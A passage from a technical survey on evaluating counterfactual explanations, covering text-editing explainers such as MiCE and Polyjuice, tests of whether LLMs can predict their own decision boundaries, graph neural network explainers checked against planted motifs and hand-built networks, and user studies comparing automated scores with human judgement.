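| It is not great for kids | Flips | 1 | 0.2 | 17 |
| It is waste for kids | Flips | 1 | 0.2 | 66 |
| It is great for no one | Stays positive | 2 | 0.4 | 19 |

The first two edits each flip the label with one word, and only perplexity is better for the grammatical one. The third doesn't flip the label, so it counts as a failure. But Wu and colleagues use it to illustrate a fault in a classifier, which still predicts "positive" for a sentence that is now plainly critical. An evaluator who looks only at flips would miss this fault.

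Perplexity becomes less sensitive to a single unlikely word as the text gets longer. In this example, "waste" is 1,000 times less likely than "great", so substituting it multiplies the perplexity of a five-word sentence by about 4. In a 200-word review, the same substitution would raise perplexity by only 3.5%.

Edit distance has a different weakness, which is that it counts replacing "great" with "good" the same as replacing it with "terrible". *iFlip* instead measures how similar the original and edited texts are in meaning, using numerical representations from another network. Maximising this similarity is odd for sentiment, since a sensible counterfactual often has to reverse the meaning.

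### MiCE and Polyjuice

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) presents an early explainer built around these criteria. MiCE uses the language model T5 as an editor, first training it to fill gaps in texts when given their labels. The gaps replace the words to which the classifier is most sensitive. To explain a new prediction, MiCE blanks out part of the text, gives the editor the target label, and runs the classifier on the filled-in texts. It varies how much it blanks out to find a small edit that flips the prediction.

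On film reviews, MiCE flipped every prediction and changed 17% of the words on average. On multiple-choice reading questions, it flipped 92% and changed 33%. Ross and colleagues measured fluency by dividing a language model's prediction loss on the edited text by its loss on the original. A value of 1 means the texts are equally fluent, and MiCE scored between 0.97 and 0.98. This slightly overstates its fluency, because the scorer was the same version of T5 they had built the editor from.

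One review praised a film's "outstanding acting" and ended with the rating "7/10". MiCE changed only the rating, to "4/10", and the classifier's prediction went from positive to negative. Ross and colleagues then examined 902 edits that had each changed at most 5% of a review. Numerical ratings were among the words that MiCE had removed or inserted far more often than their frequency in the reviews would predict. The classifier had apparently learned to rely on the score at the end of reviews in general, not just in this one.

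They also compared MiCE's edits with those people had made to reverse the sentiment of 76 reviews. Both sets of edits flipped the prediction every time. The people changed 15% of the words and MiCE changed 18%, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that the people had changed.

Polyjuice generates edits without using the classifier. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, another language model, on pairs of similar sentences labelled with the type of change, such as negation or deletion. A user can request a type of change, run the classifier on the results and keep the useful ones. Polyjuice discards an edit if its log-probability is more than 10 below the original's, meaning it is more than about 22,000 times less likely. "It is waste for kids" in the example above would pass this filter, since it is only 1,000 times less likely.

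*A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compares Polyjuice with three other kinds of method. HotFlip is an adversarial attack that swaps words, CLOSS swaps words but considers only replacements that are likely under a language model, and FIZLE prompts GPT-4 Turbo for a counterfactual. The table gives the results on sentences from film reviews, where similarity is 1 minus the normalised edit distance.

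| Method | Flip rate | Similarity | Median perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotFlip | 0.63 | 0.86 | 653 |
| CLOSS | 0.96 | 0.75 | 489 |
| FIZLE (simple version) | 0.88 | 0.70 | 277 |
| Polyjuice | 0.35 | 0.53 | 139 |

The methods that changed the least text produced the least natural sentences. *CREST* (2023) similarly reports that optimising directly for closeness can make text counterfactuals less fluent and less likely to flip the label.

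On a second task, judging whether a sentence answers a question, FIZLE's flip rate fell to 0.42, while CLOSS reached 0.99. CLOSS uses the classifier's gradients, whereas FIZLE uses GPT-4 Turbo to choose edits without access to the classifier's internals. That access matters less for sentiment, where replacing "loved" with "hated" will flip almost any classifier's prediction.

### Asking a model to explain itself

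If the classifier is itself a language model, we can ask it to write a counterfactual for its own prediction. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested this in three steps in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. The model first makes a prediction from a description, such as that a house costs less than $1.5 million. The model then revises the description to one for which it would have given the other answer. Finally, the same model gets the revised description in a new conversation, which shows whether its answer changes.

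The new conversation matters because the earlier one contains the target answer. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, asked models to revise school maths problems to produce a target answer. When Mistral Small (24 billion parameters) solved its revised problems in a new conversation, it never got the target answer, but it did 86% of the time when the earlier conversation was still in its context.

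In one example, a Llama model correctly answered 16 to a problem about a box of sweets, and then had to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25. It changed a weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. When given the revised problem in a new conversation, the model answered 26. Its explanation was therefore wrong about both the correct answer and the answer the model would give.

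None of these tests needs a ground-truth explanation, because the model's own later answer decides whether the counterfactual works.

### Large edits that work and small edits that don't

Free text allows too many possible edits for anyone to find the smallest one that flips the answer. Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem with small tables of data put into words:

- The income task gives a person's age and education and asks whether they earn more than $50,000.
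- The house-price task gives floor area and the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors.
- The heart-disease task gives age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol.

Each task has between 1,600 and 1,936 possible inputs. Running the model on all of them gave its answer to every input, and so the exact nearest input with the other answer for each original. Excess distance is how much further the model's counterfactual is from the original than this nearest input is. It is measured in Gower distance, on a scale where 1 is the distance between opposite extremes of the data.

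They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3, with two kinds of prompt. One asked only for a revision that would change the answer. The other asked for the smallest such revision and explained how to calculate the distance. The table shows results averaged over the seven models.

| Task | Prompt | Answers flipped | Excess distance when flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | Any revision | 97% | 0.13 |
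| Income | Smallest revision | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | Any revision | 96% | 0.36 |
| House prices | Smallest revision | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | Any revision | 98% | 0.36 |
| Heart disease | Smallest revision | 27% | 0.02 |

When the models weren't asked for a small edit, they nearly always flipped their answers, but their edits went far past the point where the answer changed. When o3 had to change a house so that it was worth more than $1.5 million, 46% of the time it chose the largest house in the data, which had 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of every kind of room and floor. That edit flips the answer but doesn't show how large a house has to be before o3's answer changes.

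When the prompt asked for the smallest revision, most edits were too small to flip the model's answer. The low excess distances in these rows cover only the successful edits, many of which probably started from inputs close to the decision boundary. The share of all inputs for which the model found an exact smallest counterfactual is a fairer measure. It averaged 3% with the first prompt and 15% with the second, and no model exceeded 32% on any task. On house prices, o3 flipped 40% of its answers with the second prompt and found an exact minimum for 24% of all inputs, so about 60% of its successful edits were as small as possible.

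Mayne and colleagues found that two simple explanations don't fully account for the failures. Trouble with the distance formula can't explain them all, because o3 picked the nearest of four houses correctly in all 1,000 trials. Unstable answers weren't the main cause either, at least for Llama 3.3 70B on the income task, where 91% of its failed counterfactuals failed under all 50 wordings of the question.

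A more likely cause is that the models don't try to predict their own answers. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of the reasoning traces that DeepSeek-R1 70B produced on house prices and found no explicit attempt to do so. The model often wrote as if some other system were making the decision. They then told it to propose at least five candidates and imagine its answer to each in a new conversation. The flip rate rose only from 21% to 23%, and the edits became slightly larger. The researchers suggest that training gives models no incentive to learn how they would behave in a separate conversation.

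### Tests from 2026

The strongest of those seven models dates from April 2025. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran a similar test on film reviews and on pairs of sentences where one may follow from the other. Their prompts asked for minimal changes, yet the largest models flipped between 82% and 96% of their answers. The smallest Llama model flipped only 3% to 6% on film reviews. The flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

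This looks much better than Mayne and colleagues' result, but the models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, were no newer. The task probably explains the difference, because a model can reverse the sentiment of a review with a few obvious words, whereas with house prices it has to locate a numerical threshold.

Kalyvas and colleagues also measured only how close the edited text was to the original. They did not compare the edit with the smallest one that would flip the answer. Their prompts include the sentence "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." One counterfactual makes it positive by replacing every word after "was" except "and", for a distance of 7 out of 11 words. Another does so by changing only "dull", "predictable" and "failed", for a distance of 3, and even this may not be the smallest edit that would flip the answer.

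The second counterfactual came from a prompt with instructions to list the words that caused the model's answer, then change only those. Kalyvas and colleagues write that this prompt produces smaller edits but lowers the flip rate. Their figures show a lower flip rate only in comparison with a prompt that keeps the original answer in the conversation. Averaged over all models and both tasks, the word-listing prompt flipped 63% of answers, compared with 65% for the prompt that keeps the original answer and 62% for the plain prompt.

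Training can ease the conflict between flipping the answer and making a small edit. In *MACRO*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four small Qwen3 and Gemma3 models write several counterfactuals for each text in seven languages. They scored each counterfactual on whether it flipped the answer and how little it changed the text, then trained the models to prefer the best to the worst. Flip rates were on average 13% higher than with a prompt-only approach, and the edited texts stayed slightly closer in meaning to the originals. This fits Mayne and colleagues' suggestion about incentives. But the trained model's own answers determine whether its edits count as flips, so some of the gain could come from those answers becoming easier to flip.

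Neither of these 2026 studies measured how far a leading model's counterfactuals were from a true minimum, so they don't show whether the conflict that Mayne and colleagues found still exists in leading models.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did test newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but with a different question. Each model explained an answer in ordinary words, and other language models then used the explanation to predict its answer to a similar case from real data. The score is

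gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 78% removes 8 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 27%. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The models' own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

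Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was avoiding active intervention. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that the size of the gain also depends on which similar cases the predictors have to judge.

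### Predicting an answer without explaining it

A self-written counterfactual is a prediction about the model's behaviour that a new conversation can test. A correct prediction doesn't always require self-knowledge. Anyone who knows that large houses are expensive could have written o3's 10,000-square-foot counterfactual. To test for self-knowledge, researchers could have a second model write counterfactuals for the first, then compare their flip rate with that of the first model's own counterfactuals at equal edit sizes.

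A failed flip doesn't show that the model named the wrong reason, either. If a model predicts that it would have called a house expensive at 3,000 square feet, but its answer changes only at 3,500, the prediction is false even though floor area did affect the answer.

A model that can send questions to a fresh copy of itself could pass the test easily by trying revisions until the answer changed. Its counterfactuals would be accurate and could be minimal, which is what a user needs. But they would come from the same kind of search that an outside explainer performs, so they would no longer be evidence that the model can predict itself.

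Even perfect scores would not show why the model answered as it did. Two models could give the same answers for all 1,600 houses even if one estimates a price from the floor area and the number of rooms, while the other compares the house with listings memorized in training. They would have the same smallest counterfactuals, so the test couldn't distinguish them.

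## Checking the criteria where the answer is known

When researchers know the correct explanation, they can test the behaviour-based scores. They rank several explainers by how the classifier responds to their explanations, rank the same explainers by how much of the known answer they recover, and compare the two rankings. If the rankings agree, that is some reason to trust the scores on data with no known answer.

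### Four explainers ranked two ways

Tan and colleagues made this comparison for their necessity and sufficiency scores. If Sᵢ is the explanation for graph Gᵢ, the scores over N graphs are

sufficiency = (1/N) Σ 1[f(Sᵢ) = f(Gᵢ)]

necessity = (1/N) Σ 1[f(Gᵢ∖Sᵢ) ≠ f(Gᵢ)]

combined score = 2 × sufficiency × necessity / (sufficiency + necessity)

The combined score is low if either part is low. They measured agreement with the motif using F₁, which combines precision and recall in the same way. Precision is the share of the explanation's edges that are in the motif, and recall is the share of the motif's edges that are in the explanation. They also used accuracy, the share of all edges that the explanation correctly places inside or outside the motif.

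The table shows how well the combined score's ranking of explainers matched each motif ranking. Kendall's τ is the share of explainer pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, and Spearman's ρ is the correlation between the ranks.

| Motif score | BA-Shapes | Tree-Cycles | Filtered Mutagenicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F₁ | τ = 1.00, ρ = 1.00 | τ = 1.00, ρ = 1.00 | τ = 1.00, ρ = 1.00 |
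| Accuracy | τ = 0.66, ρ = 0.79 | τ = 1.00, ρ = 1.00 | τ = 0.66, ρ = 0.79 |

These values are weaker evidence than they look because they come from only four explainers. Four explainers have 24 possible orders, so two unrelated rankings would match perfectly about 4% of the time. They would reach a τ of at least 0.66, which allows one swapped pair of neighbours, about 17% of the time. Three perfect matches are stronger evidence than one, but all three come from the same four explainers. One of them, CF², optimises both parts of the combined score and came first on every dataset.

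The prediction flips also don't explain the agreement. Necessity is the part that resembles flip rate, and it had little to do with F₁ on Mutagenicity.

| Explainer | Necessity | Sufficiency | Motif F₁ | Motif precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CF² | 97% | 100% | 73% | 65% |
| GNNExplainer | 72% | 97% | 69% | 60% |
| Gem | 83% | 76% | 55% | 63% |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 96% | 7% | 47% | 66% |

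Sufficiency alone ranks the explainers in the same order as F₁ on all three datasets. Necessity has a τ of 0 with F₁ on BA-Shapes and Mutagenicity, and it can't rank the explainers on Tree-Cycles because they all score 100%.

F₁ is a harsh measure for counterfactuals because removing one or two edges is enough to break a motif, so recall is low. Precision is fairer, and ranking the explainers by necessity gives an order closer to the precision ranking than to the F₁ ranking, with one pair swapped on BA-Shapes and one on Mutagenicity. With only four explainers, this is weak evidence that edges whose removal flips the prediction belong to the motif.

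Tan and colleagues also chose favourable data. They kept only mutagenic molecules that contain a benzene ring with NO₂ attached and non-mutagenic molecules that don't. This removed 47% of the dataset, including 81% of the mutagenic molecules. Their classifiers were about 98% accurate on all three datasets, so they probably relied on something close to the motif. The study provides little evidence about what happens when a classifier relies on something else.

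### Flips away from the motif

Villia and colleagues compared six explainers, five of them on graph classification. Their baseline was again a random search that stops at the first flip, with up to two deletions and two additions. In BA-2Motifs, each graph has 25 nodes and contains either a house or a five-node ring, and this motif determines the graph's label. In a three-class version, a third of the graphs have a motif with one edge missing and get their own label.

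They measured motif proximity, the share of edited edges that touch the motif. All columns except the last are for the two-class version.

| Method | Flip rate | Mean edits | Minimality | Motif proximity | Motif proximity, three classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random search | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| GCFExplainer | 1.00 | 4.30 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| CF² | 0.79 | 5.06 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
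| D4Explainer | 0.88 | 36.72 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| RSGG-CE | 0.96 | 8.53 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| GIST | 0.57 | 29.64 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The random search gets perfect scores for flips, size and minimality (a single edit is automatically minimal), yet 40% of its edits don't touch the motif. Villia and colleagues conclude that a high flip rate and small explanations are not enough to establish quality.

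The two-class results don't support this conclusion well, because the random search also had the highest motif proximity. Choosing a method by flips and size would therefore have led to the same choice as using the motif. The three-class results are better evidence, because the random search again flipped every prediction with one edit but had the lowest motif proximity. CF² had the highest, although it flipped only 49% of predictions.

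If an edge touches the motif whenever either end is in it, a randomly added edge would do so 37% of the time, because 110 of the 300 pairs of nodes in a 25-node graph include at least one of the five motif nodes. For a randomly deleted edge, the figure is about 25%. The random search's 0.60 is well above both figures, which suggests that the two-class classifier was unusually sensitive to changes around the motif. The 0.24 is no better than chance.

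Changing the label requires altering the motif, but changing the classifier's prediction may not, although Villia and colleagues reason that it should. If an edit elsewhere flips the prediction, the classifier doesn't depend on the motif alone, and an explainer's report of that edit is accurate. On this reading, the random search's low score is evidence about the classifier. If the search tries single edits in random order, the edits it finds are a random sample of all those that flip the prediction, and in the three-class version about three quarters of those it found were away from the motif. Villia and colleagues don't report how accurate their classifiers were, so the network may have been badly trained.

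A sensible edit can also score poorly on motif proximity. The datasets' edge counts imply that the part of the graph outside the motif is a tree, so joining two of its nodes that are four steps apart creates a new five-node ring. In a graph whose planted ring is missing an edge, this edit adds the feature that should identify the ring class without changing the planted motif.

Results for CF-GNNExplainer suggest that its scores depend heavily on the classifier. On BA-Shapes, Lucic and colleagues reported that it flipped 61% of predictions with 96% motif accuracy. Villia and colleagues reported 100% flipped but a motif proximity of only 0.64, although proximity is the easier measure because it requires touching the motif rather than lying inside it. Different settings may explain some of the gap, but the two teams also trained different classifiers.

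Artificial data can't settle which reading is right, because the researchers know the rule behind the labels but not the rule the classifier learned. The same is true of *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025), a benchmark of real molecules with known labelling rules. Its classifiers are ordinary trained networks, and Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) point out in *WOMBAT* that a poor score could therefore be the fault of either the explainer or the classifier. Telling which is at fault requires a classifier whose own rule is known.

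### The planted answer as an explainer

*GInX-Eval* scores the planted answer as if an explainer had produced it. For comparison, it also scores random edges and an inverted answer, which ranks the motif's edges as the least important.

The first test uses a common faithfulness score,

faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) Σ |p(Gᵢ) − p(Sᵢ)|

where p is the probability of the true label. This is a graded version of sufficiency. The planted answer scored only about 0.5 on every dataset that had one, except Benzene. On BA-2Motifs, random edges scored highest, and on a dataset of handwritten digits turned into graphs, the inverted answer did. Sufficiency accounted for all the agreement that Tan and colleagues found, so these results are a serious warning against generalising from their three datasets.

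A motif on its own looks unlike any graph the classifier saw in training, which may explain the low scores. The second test therefore removes the top-ranked fraction t of edges from all the graphs, trains the classifier further on what is left, and computes

GInX(t) = 1 − accuracy on the reduced test graphs

A high value means that the classifier could not recover the lost information from the remaining edges.

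With the extra training, accuracy on an artificial dataset of houses and grids fell sharply when the 10% of edges ranked highest by the planted answer were removed, but not when the inverted answer was used to rank them. Without the extra training, accuracy fell in both cases, so deleting enough irrelevant edges can also change predictions. This is a reason to distrust flips that take many deletions.

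The test does not reliably separate correct explanations from random ones. On every dataset except Benzene, removing random edges lowered accuracy about as much as removing the planted explanation, perhaps because losing a few edges is enough to break a motif.

The extra training also changes the classifier under test. Suppose the original classifier recognises houses by their triangular roofs. Once the roofs are removed, further training could teach it to use the squares instead, and its accuracy would recover. The triangle would then look unimportant even though the original classifier relied on it. The GInX score is therefore a better test of whether the planted answer contains useful information than of whether a particular classifier uses it.

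### Building the rule into the classifier

A more direct approach is to set a network's weights by hand so that it follows a chosen rule. *A True-to-the-Model Axiomatic Benchmark for Graph-Based Explainers* (Monti, Bajardi and colleagues, 2024) did this to test explanations based on node features. *A True-to-the-model Benchmark for Edge-level Attributions of GNN Explainers* (Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson, 2025) extended the idea to edges.

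Nerini and colleagues' network gives each unlabelled node the majority label among its neighbours, and can repeat this over several layers. If a node has three neighbours labelled "red" and one labelled "blue", a one-layer network predicts red. Deleting the edge to one red neighbour still leaves a red majority of two to one, but deleting two such edges leaves a tie, which they count as losing the prediction.

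They define the correct answer as every edge that belongs to at least one irreducible set of deletions. In the example, any two of the three red edges form such a set, so the answer is all three red edges, without the blue one. A counterfactual explainer that deletes two red edges is right but recovers only two thirds of the answer.

Because flips define the answer here, their agreement with it proves nothing by itself. But Nerini and colleagues also prove that, in the two-layer network, the answer includes all the edges that carry the predicted label towards the node, which connects the flips to how the network works.

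Four explainers that score individual edges made errors on this network, and a faulty classifier can't have caused them. On ogbn-arxiv, the large citation network, one gradient-based method averaged 66% on a precision-recall measure. Its average rose to 96% after a simple correction that treats an edge as unimportant if it only feeds into another unimportant edge.

#### Hand-built networks for molecules

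Matuszek and colleagues built 14 networks that each detect one chemical motif in real molecules. In the first layer, an atom's numbers become positive only if the atom meets set conditions, such as being a nitrogen with single bonds to at least three carbons. Later layers combine these conditions into larger structures, and the network outputs 1 if some atom meets all the final conditions. They tested each network on molecules with its motif and on more than five million without it, and found no errors.

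The complete motif provably gets perfect scores for both necessity and sufficiency. If the molecule contains only one copy, the motif is also the smallest explanation that preserves the prediction. However, removing any single atom of that copy flips the prediction, so flip rate and sparsity would together favour a one-atom explanation over the whole motif. The one-atom explanation is a correct counterfactual, but it shows very little of the pattern the network detects.

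Repeated motifs create a larger gap. Suppose a molecule has three separate copies of a five-atom motif, so the known answer has 15 atoms.

| Explanation | Atoms | Prediction kept by the explanation alone | Prediction flips without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three copies | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| One copy | 5 | Yes | No |
| One copy and one atom from each of the others | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| One atom from each copy | 3 | No | Yes |

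The three-atom explanation is the best counterfactual, and the seven-atom one is the smallest that passes both tests, but neither is the known answer. One complete copy scores zero on Tan and colleagues' combined measure, although a chemist might find it the most informative. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that, on some tasks, minimal explanations that keep the prediction have zero faithfulness by a similar measure.

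These networks also clarify Villia and colleagues' results. If a network only checks for a motif, deletions elsewhere can't flip its prediction, so every atom in an irreducible set of deletions must belong to a copy of the motif. If the BA-2Motifs classifiers had worked this way, any single deletion that flipped a prediction would have removed part of the motif. Adding an edge elsewhere could still flip the prediction by completing a new motif. Unless all the flips from distant edits came from such additions, the classifiers were using something besides the motif.

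In Matuszek and colleagues' benchmark, the known answer for a molecule without the motif is empty. Adding the missing atoms would still flip the prediction, so the benchmark would need a different kind of answer to score explainers that add atoms.

The flip test works well when an explainer simply makes a mistake. Integrated Gradients, which adds up a network's gradients as the input grows from zero to its full value, was the best method in the benchmark. But in one molecule it ranked a carbon outside the motif above some of the motif's own atoms. Removing that carbon and running the network again exposes the error, because the prediction doesn't change.

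Matuszek and colleagues also built two versions of one network that make the same predictions on real molecules. Integrated Gradients ranked the atoms perfectly for the first version, but assigned importance to irrelevant atoms in the second because of some redundant calculations. A flip test on real molecules would give the same results for both versions.

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses hand-built networks for tabular data. In one of its test cases, some features cancel the effect of others. For example, a normal temperature might lower a patient's predicted risk unless the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever. Changing only the temperature of a patient who has taken the drug would then not change the prediction, even though temperature affects the prediction for other patients.

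The benchmarks by Nerini, Matuszek, Lee and their colleagues show which explanations would score well on flips and sparsity when the rule is known. They don't test any counterfactual explainers, so they don't show how existing ones would rank.

### Correct flips that support a false explanation

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, started from explanations they knew to be false. They studied networks in which one part selects a small subgraph as the explanation and a second part predicts the label from it.

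In their simplest example, each graph contains red and blue nodes, and the label depends on which colour is more common. Every graph also has one green node and one violet node. The first part of the network can count the red and blue nodes, then select the green node if red is at least as common and the violet node otherwise. The second part can then predict the label from the colour of the selected node. The network is always right, but its explanation is a node that appears in every graph, regardless of the count.

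Azzolin and colleagues trained networks to give such explanations with little or no loss of accuracy. They then checked how often different faithfulness scores rejected the false explanations. A score based on removing the explanation, which they group with Tan and colleagues' necessity, rejected only 4% to 5% of them on a dataset of molecules and 15% to 27% on the coloured graphs. Their own score, based on whether the prediction stays the same when the rest of the graph is changed in many ways, rejected at least 94% on the molecules but only about half on the coloured graphs.

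The removal score probably fails because deleting the green node breaks the code, which can change the prediction. The counterfactual is true, since the network would have made a different prediction without the green node, but it doesn't explain why the network selected that node.

If a graph has six red nodes and five blue ones, recolouring one red node blue also flips the prediction. Both counterfactuals need only one edit, so they score the same on flip rate and sparsity, though only one reveals the count. An evaluator would have to keep the green node and vary the rest of the graph to find out that the colours matter.

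### From hand-built networks to trained ones

Matuszek and colleagues caution that their benchmark shows that a failure is possible, but not how common it is in trained networks. Their motifs contain no rings, because standard GNNs can't, in general, detect particular rings. One version of their networks outputs exactly 0 or 1 for every real molecule, and two simple gradient-based methods broke down on it. A counterfactual explainer that follows gradients might also fail on that version, yet work well on a trained network whose output changes gradually.

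The known rules are also unusually simple. A large trained model may add up hundreds of weak cues rather than depend on whether a motif is present. Many unrelated sets of edits could then flip the same prediction, and recovering one set would give little information about the others.

One way to narrow the gap would be to train an ordinary network on labels from a hand-built one, then compare their predictions on thousands of edited graphs. If they nearly always agreed, the hand-built network's rule would be a reasonable answer key for the trained network, at least for edits of that kind. This works only when someone can write down a rule that closely matches the trained network's predictions, which nobody can do for most large models.

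## Whether the scores match human judgement

Researchers often justify small, realistic edits by saying that people understand them more easily. Villia and colleagues, for example, call GIST's explanations too large to be practical for human understanding. Experiments with people can test these claims.

Such experiments used to be rare. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, a 2021 review of 100 methods for producing counterfactuals, found that researchers had tested only about a fifth of them on users. Only 7 of the 100 papers compared methods in a user study.

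### Seven scores and 167 people

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, compared automated scores with ratings of 85 counterfactuals by 167 people recruited online. The counterfactuals were for three classifiers, which predicted whether a mushroom was poisonous (30 counterfactuals), a person's level of obesity (30) and whether a patient had heart disease (25). Each counterfactual appeared as a table with the changed features highlighted. Each participant saw 12, so each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings.

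Participants rated whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying, on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"). "Plausible" could mean either realistic or convincing here. They answered the five questions so similarly that Liedeker and colleagues also averaged the answers into one quality score.

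They compared the ratings with seven automated scores:

| Score | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| Sparsity | How many features changed |
| Proximity | How far the features moved in total |
| Closeness | Distance to the five nearest training examples |
| Diversity | How unrelated the changed features are to each other |
| Oracle score | How strongly the classifier and a second model both predict the new class |
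| Trust score | How much nearer the edited input is to examples of its predicted class than to those of any other class |
| Completeness | How much of the importance of the classifier's top five features belongs to those that changed |

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score had a statistically significant correlation with the quality score. The correlation was 0.31, so the trust score accounted for about 9% of the variation in quality. The other six correlations were between -0.1 and 0.1.

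The results also differed between datasets. For mushrooms, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity correlated negatively with several ratings, between −0.38 and −0.64. For obesity, diversity, the trust score and completeness correlated positively, between 0.37 and 0.52. For heart disease, no correlation was significant. Liedeker and colleagues tested 126 correlations within the three datasets, so we would expect about six to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

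They conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms but more comprehensive explanations for obesity. This is correct only if they reversed the rating scale before calculating the correlations, which they don't mention doing. On the scale they describe, a low number is a good rating, so without the reversal the same correlations would mean that people preferred larger changes for mushrooms. The scores match the ratings only weakly in either case.

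Combining the scores didn't help much. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of the seven scores with five kinds of predictive model. They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average every time, and negative for worse ones. Linear regression averaged −1.25 and random forests, the best of the five, averaged −0.47. Random forests did better in the example they present in detail, which was predicting satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations. Their R² there averaged 0.07, and the best combination, which used three scores, reached 0.33. Adding more scores made the predictions worse.

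Some of this failure is unsurprising, because 25 or 30 counterfactuals per dataset is little data for a model with seven inputs. The study had a good chance of detecting a strong relationship within a dataset but could easily have missed a moderate one. All 85 counterfactuals also came from one explainer, and their average quality scores varied little (standard deviation 0.22). People might agree more with the scores if the comparison included some very bad explanations.

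### Why a tiny edit can seem unconvincing

In *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024) asked 362 people in Japan who were interested in a car loan to submit details such as their education, job and working hours. Everyone received a rejection, along with five sets of changes that would supposedly have secured the loan. Participants rated separately whether each set was a reasonable explanation and whether they would carry it out.

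Neither the number of changes nor their total size was related to whether people accepted the explanation. One participant, told that a university degree instead of a junior college one would have been enough, responded, "That's it?" People's willingness to act fell as the changes grew, then levelled off. These results give some support for using edit sparsity to measure how willing people are to follow advice, but not to measure how well the advice explains a rejection.

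A simple correlation could also miss a preference for moderate detail, because a dislike of very short explanations can cancel out a dislike of very long ones. Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, found signs of such a preference in 206 people's ratings of 30 counterfactuals. Satisfaction tended to be high when people considered the complexity about right, and low when they found the explanation much too simple or too complex.

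The best predictors of satisfaction in those ratings were whether people thought they could make the changes and whether they trusted that the changes would work. But *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), which first reported the data, found that nearly all the rated qualities were correlated and suggested that people judge an explanation as a whole. Someone who likes an explanation may therefore rate it as more feasible.

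People also disagree about which changes are easy. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) first asked 20 people to choose between pairs of changes that would get a loan approved. In each pair, one option had the smaller total change and the researchers had estimated that the other would be easier. People chose the smaller total change 64% of the time and the option estimated to be easier 36% of the time.

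A second experiment used 41 people's earlier choices to estimate how hard each person found each type of change. People then chose the option estimated to be easier for them 80% of the time. Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026) propose using language models to supply more of these comparisons in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*. This would be cheaper than asking people, but it could miss the differences between people that made the personal estimates useful.

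### Liking, predicting and acting

None of these ratings measure whether an explanation helps someone predict the model. Researchers can test this by asking people what the model will do with new inputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes predicting the model's output for a given input from predicting how the model will respond to a changed input. The new input has to differ from the counterfactual, which already reveals the model's answer for the edited version. Collecting predictions before people see the explanation, as *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* does, also helps because people may already be able to guess the answer without it.

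Better predictions and greater satisfaction don't reliably go together. Domnich and colleagues cite an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which counterfactuals increased satisfaction and trust but didn't significantly improve predictions compared with simpler explanations. In another experiment, by Wang and Yin, counterfactuals improved predictions without reliably increasing confidence or trust.

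In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer tested a different ability, how well people act after seeing counterfactuals, with a game about feeding aliens. Players chose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a model determined whether the pack of aliens grew or shrank. After every second round, players saw what choices would have worked better. One group saw the closest counterfactuals, while the other saw only combinations from the model's training data, which the researchers treated as plausible.

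Among the 74 players left after quality checks, those who saw the closest counterfactuals had larger packs in the last two of the 12 rounds than those who saw the plausible ones. The researchers had expected the plausible counterfactuals to help more. The difference in learning between the groups was small. The groups found the feedback about equally useful (3.70 and 3.64 out of 5) and were about equally good at naming the plants that mattered.

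The players' difficulty in learning from plausible counterfactuals is weak evidence against the value of realism. The training data were sampled from every possible combination of plants, so a combination missing from the sample was as realistic as one in it. The plausible counterfactuals also differed more from the players' own choices, which alone could have made them harder to learn from. Players knew nothing about alien diets, whereas a chemist could use existing knowledge to interpret a realistic molecule.

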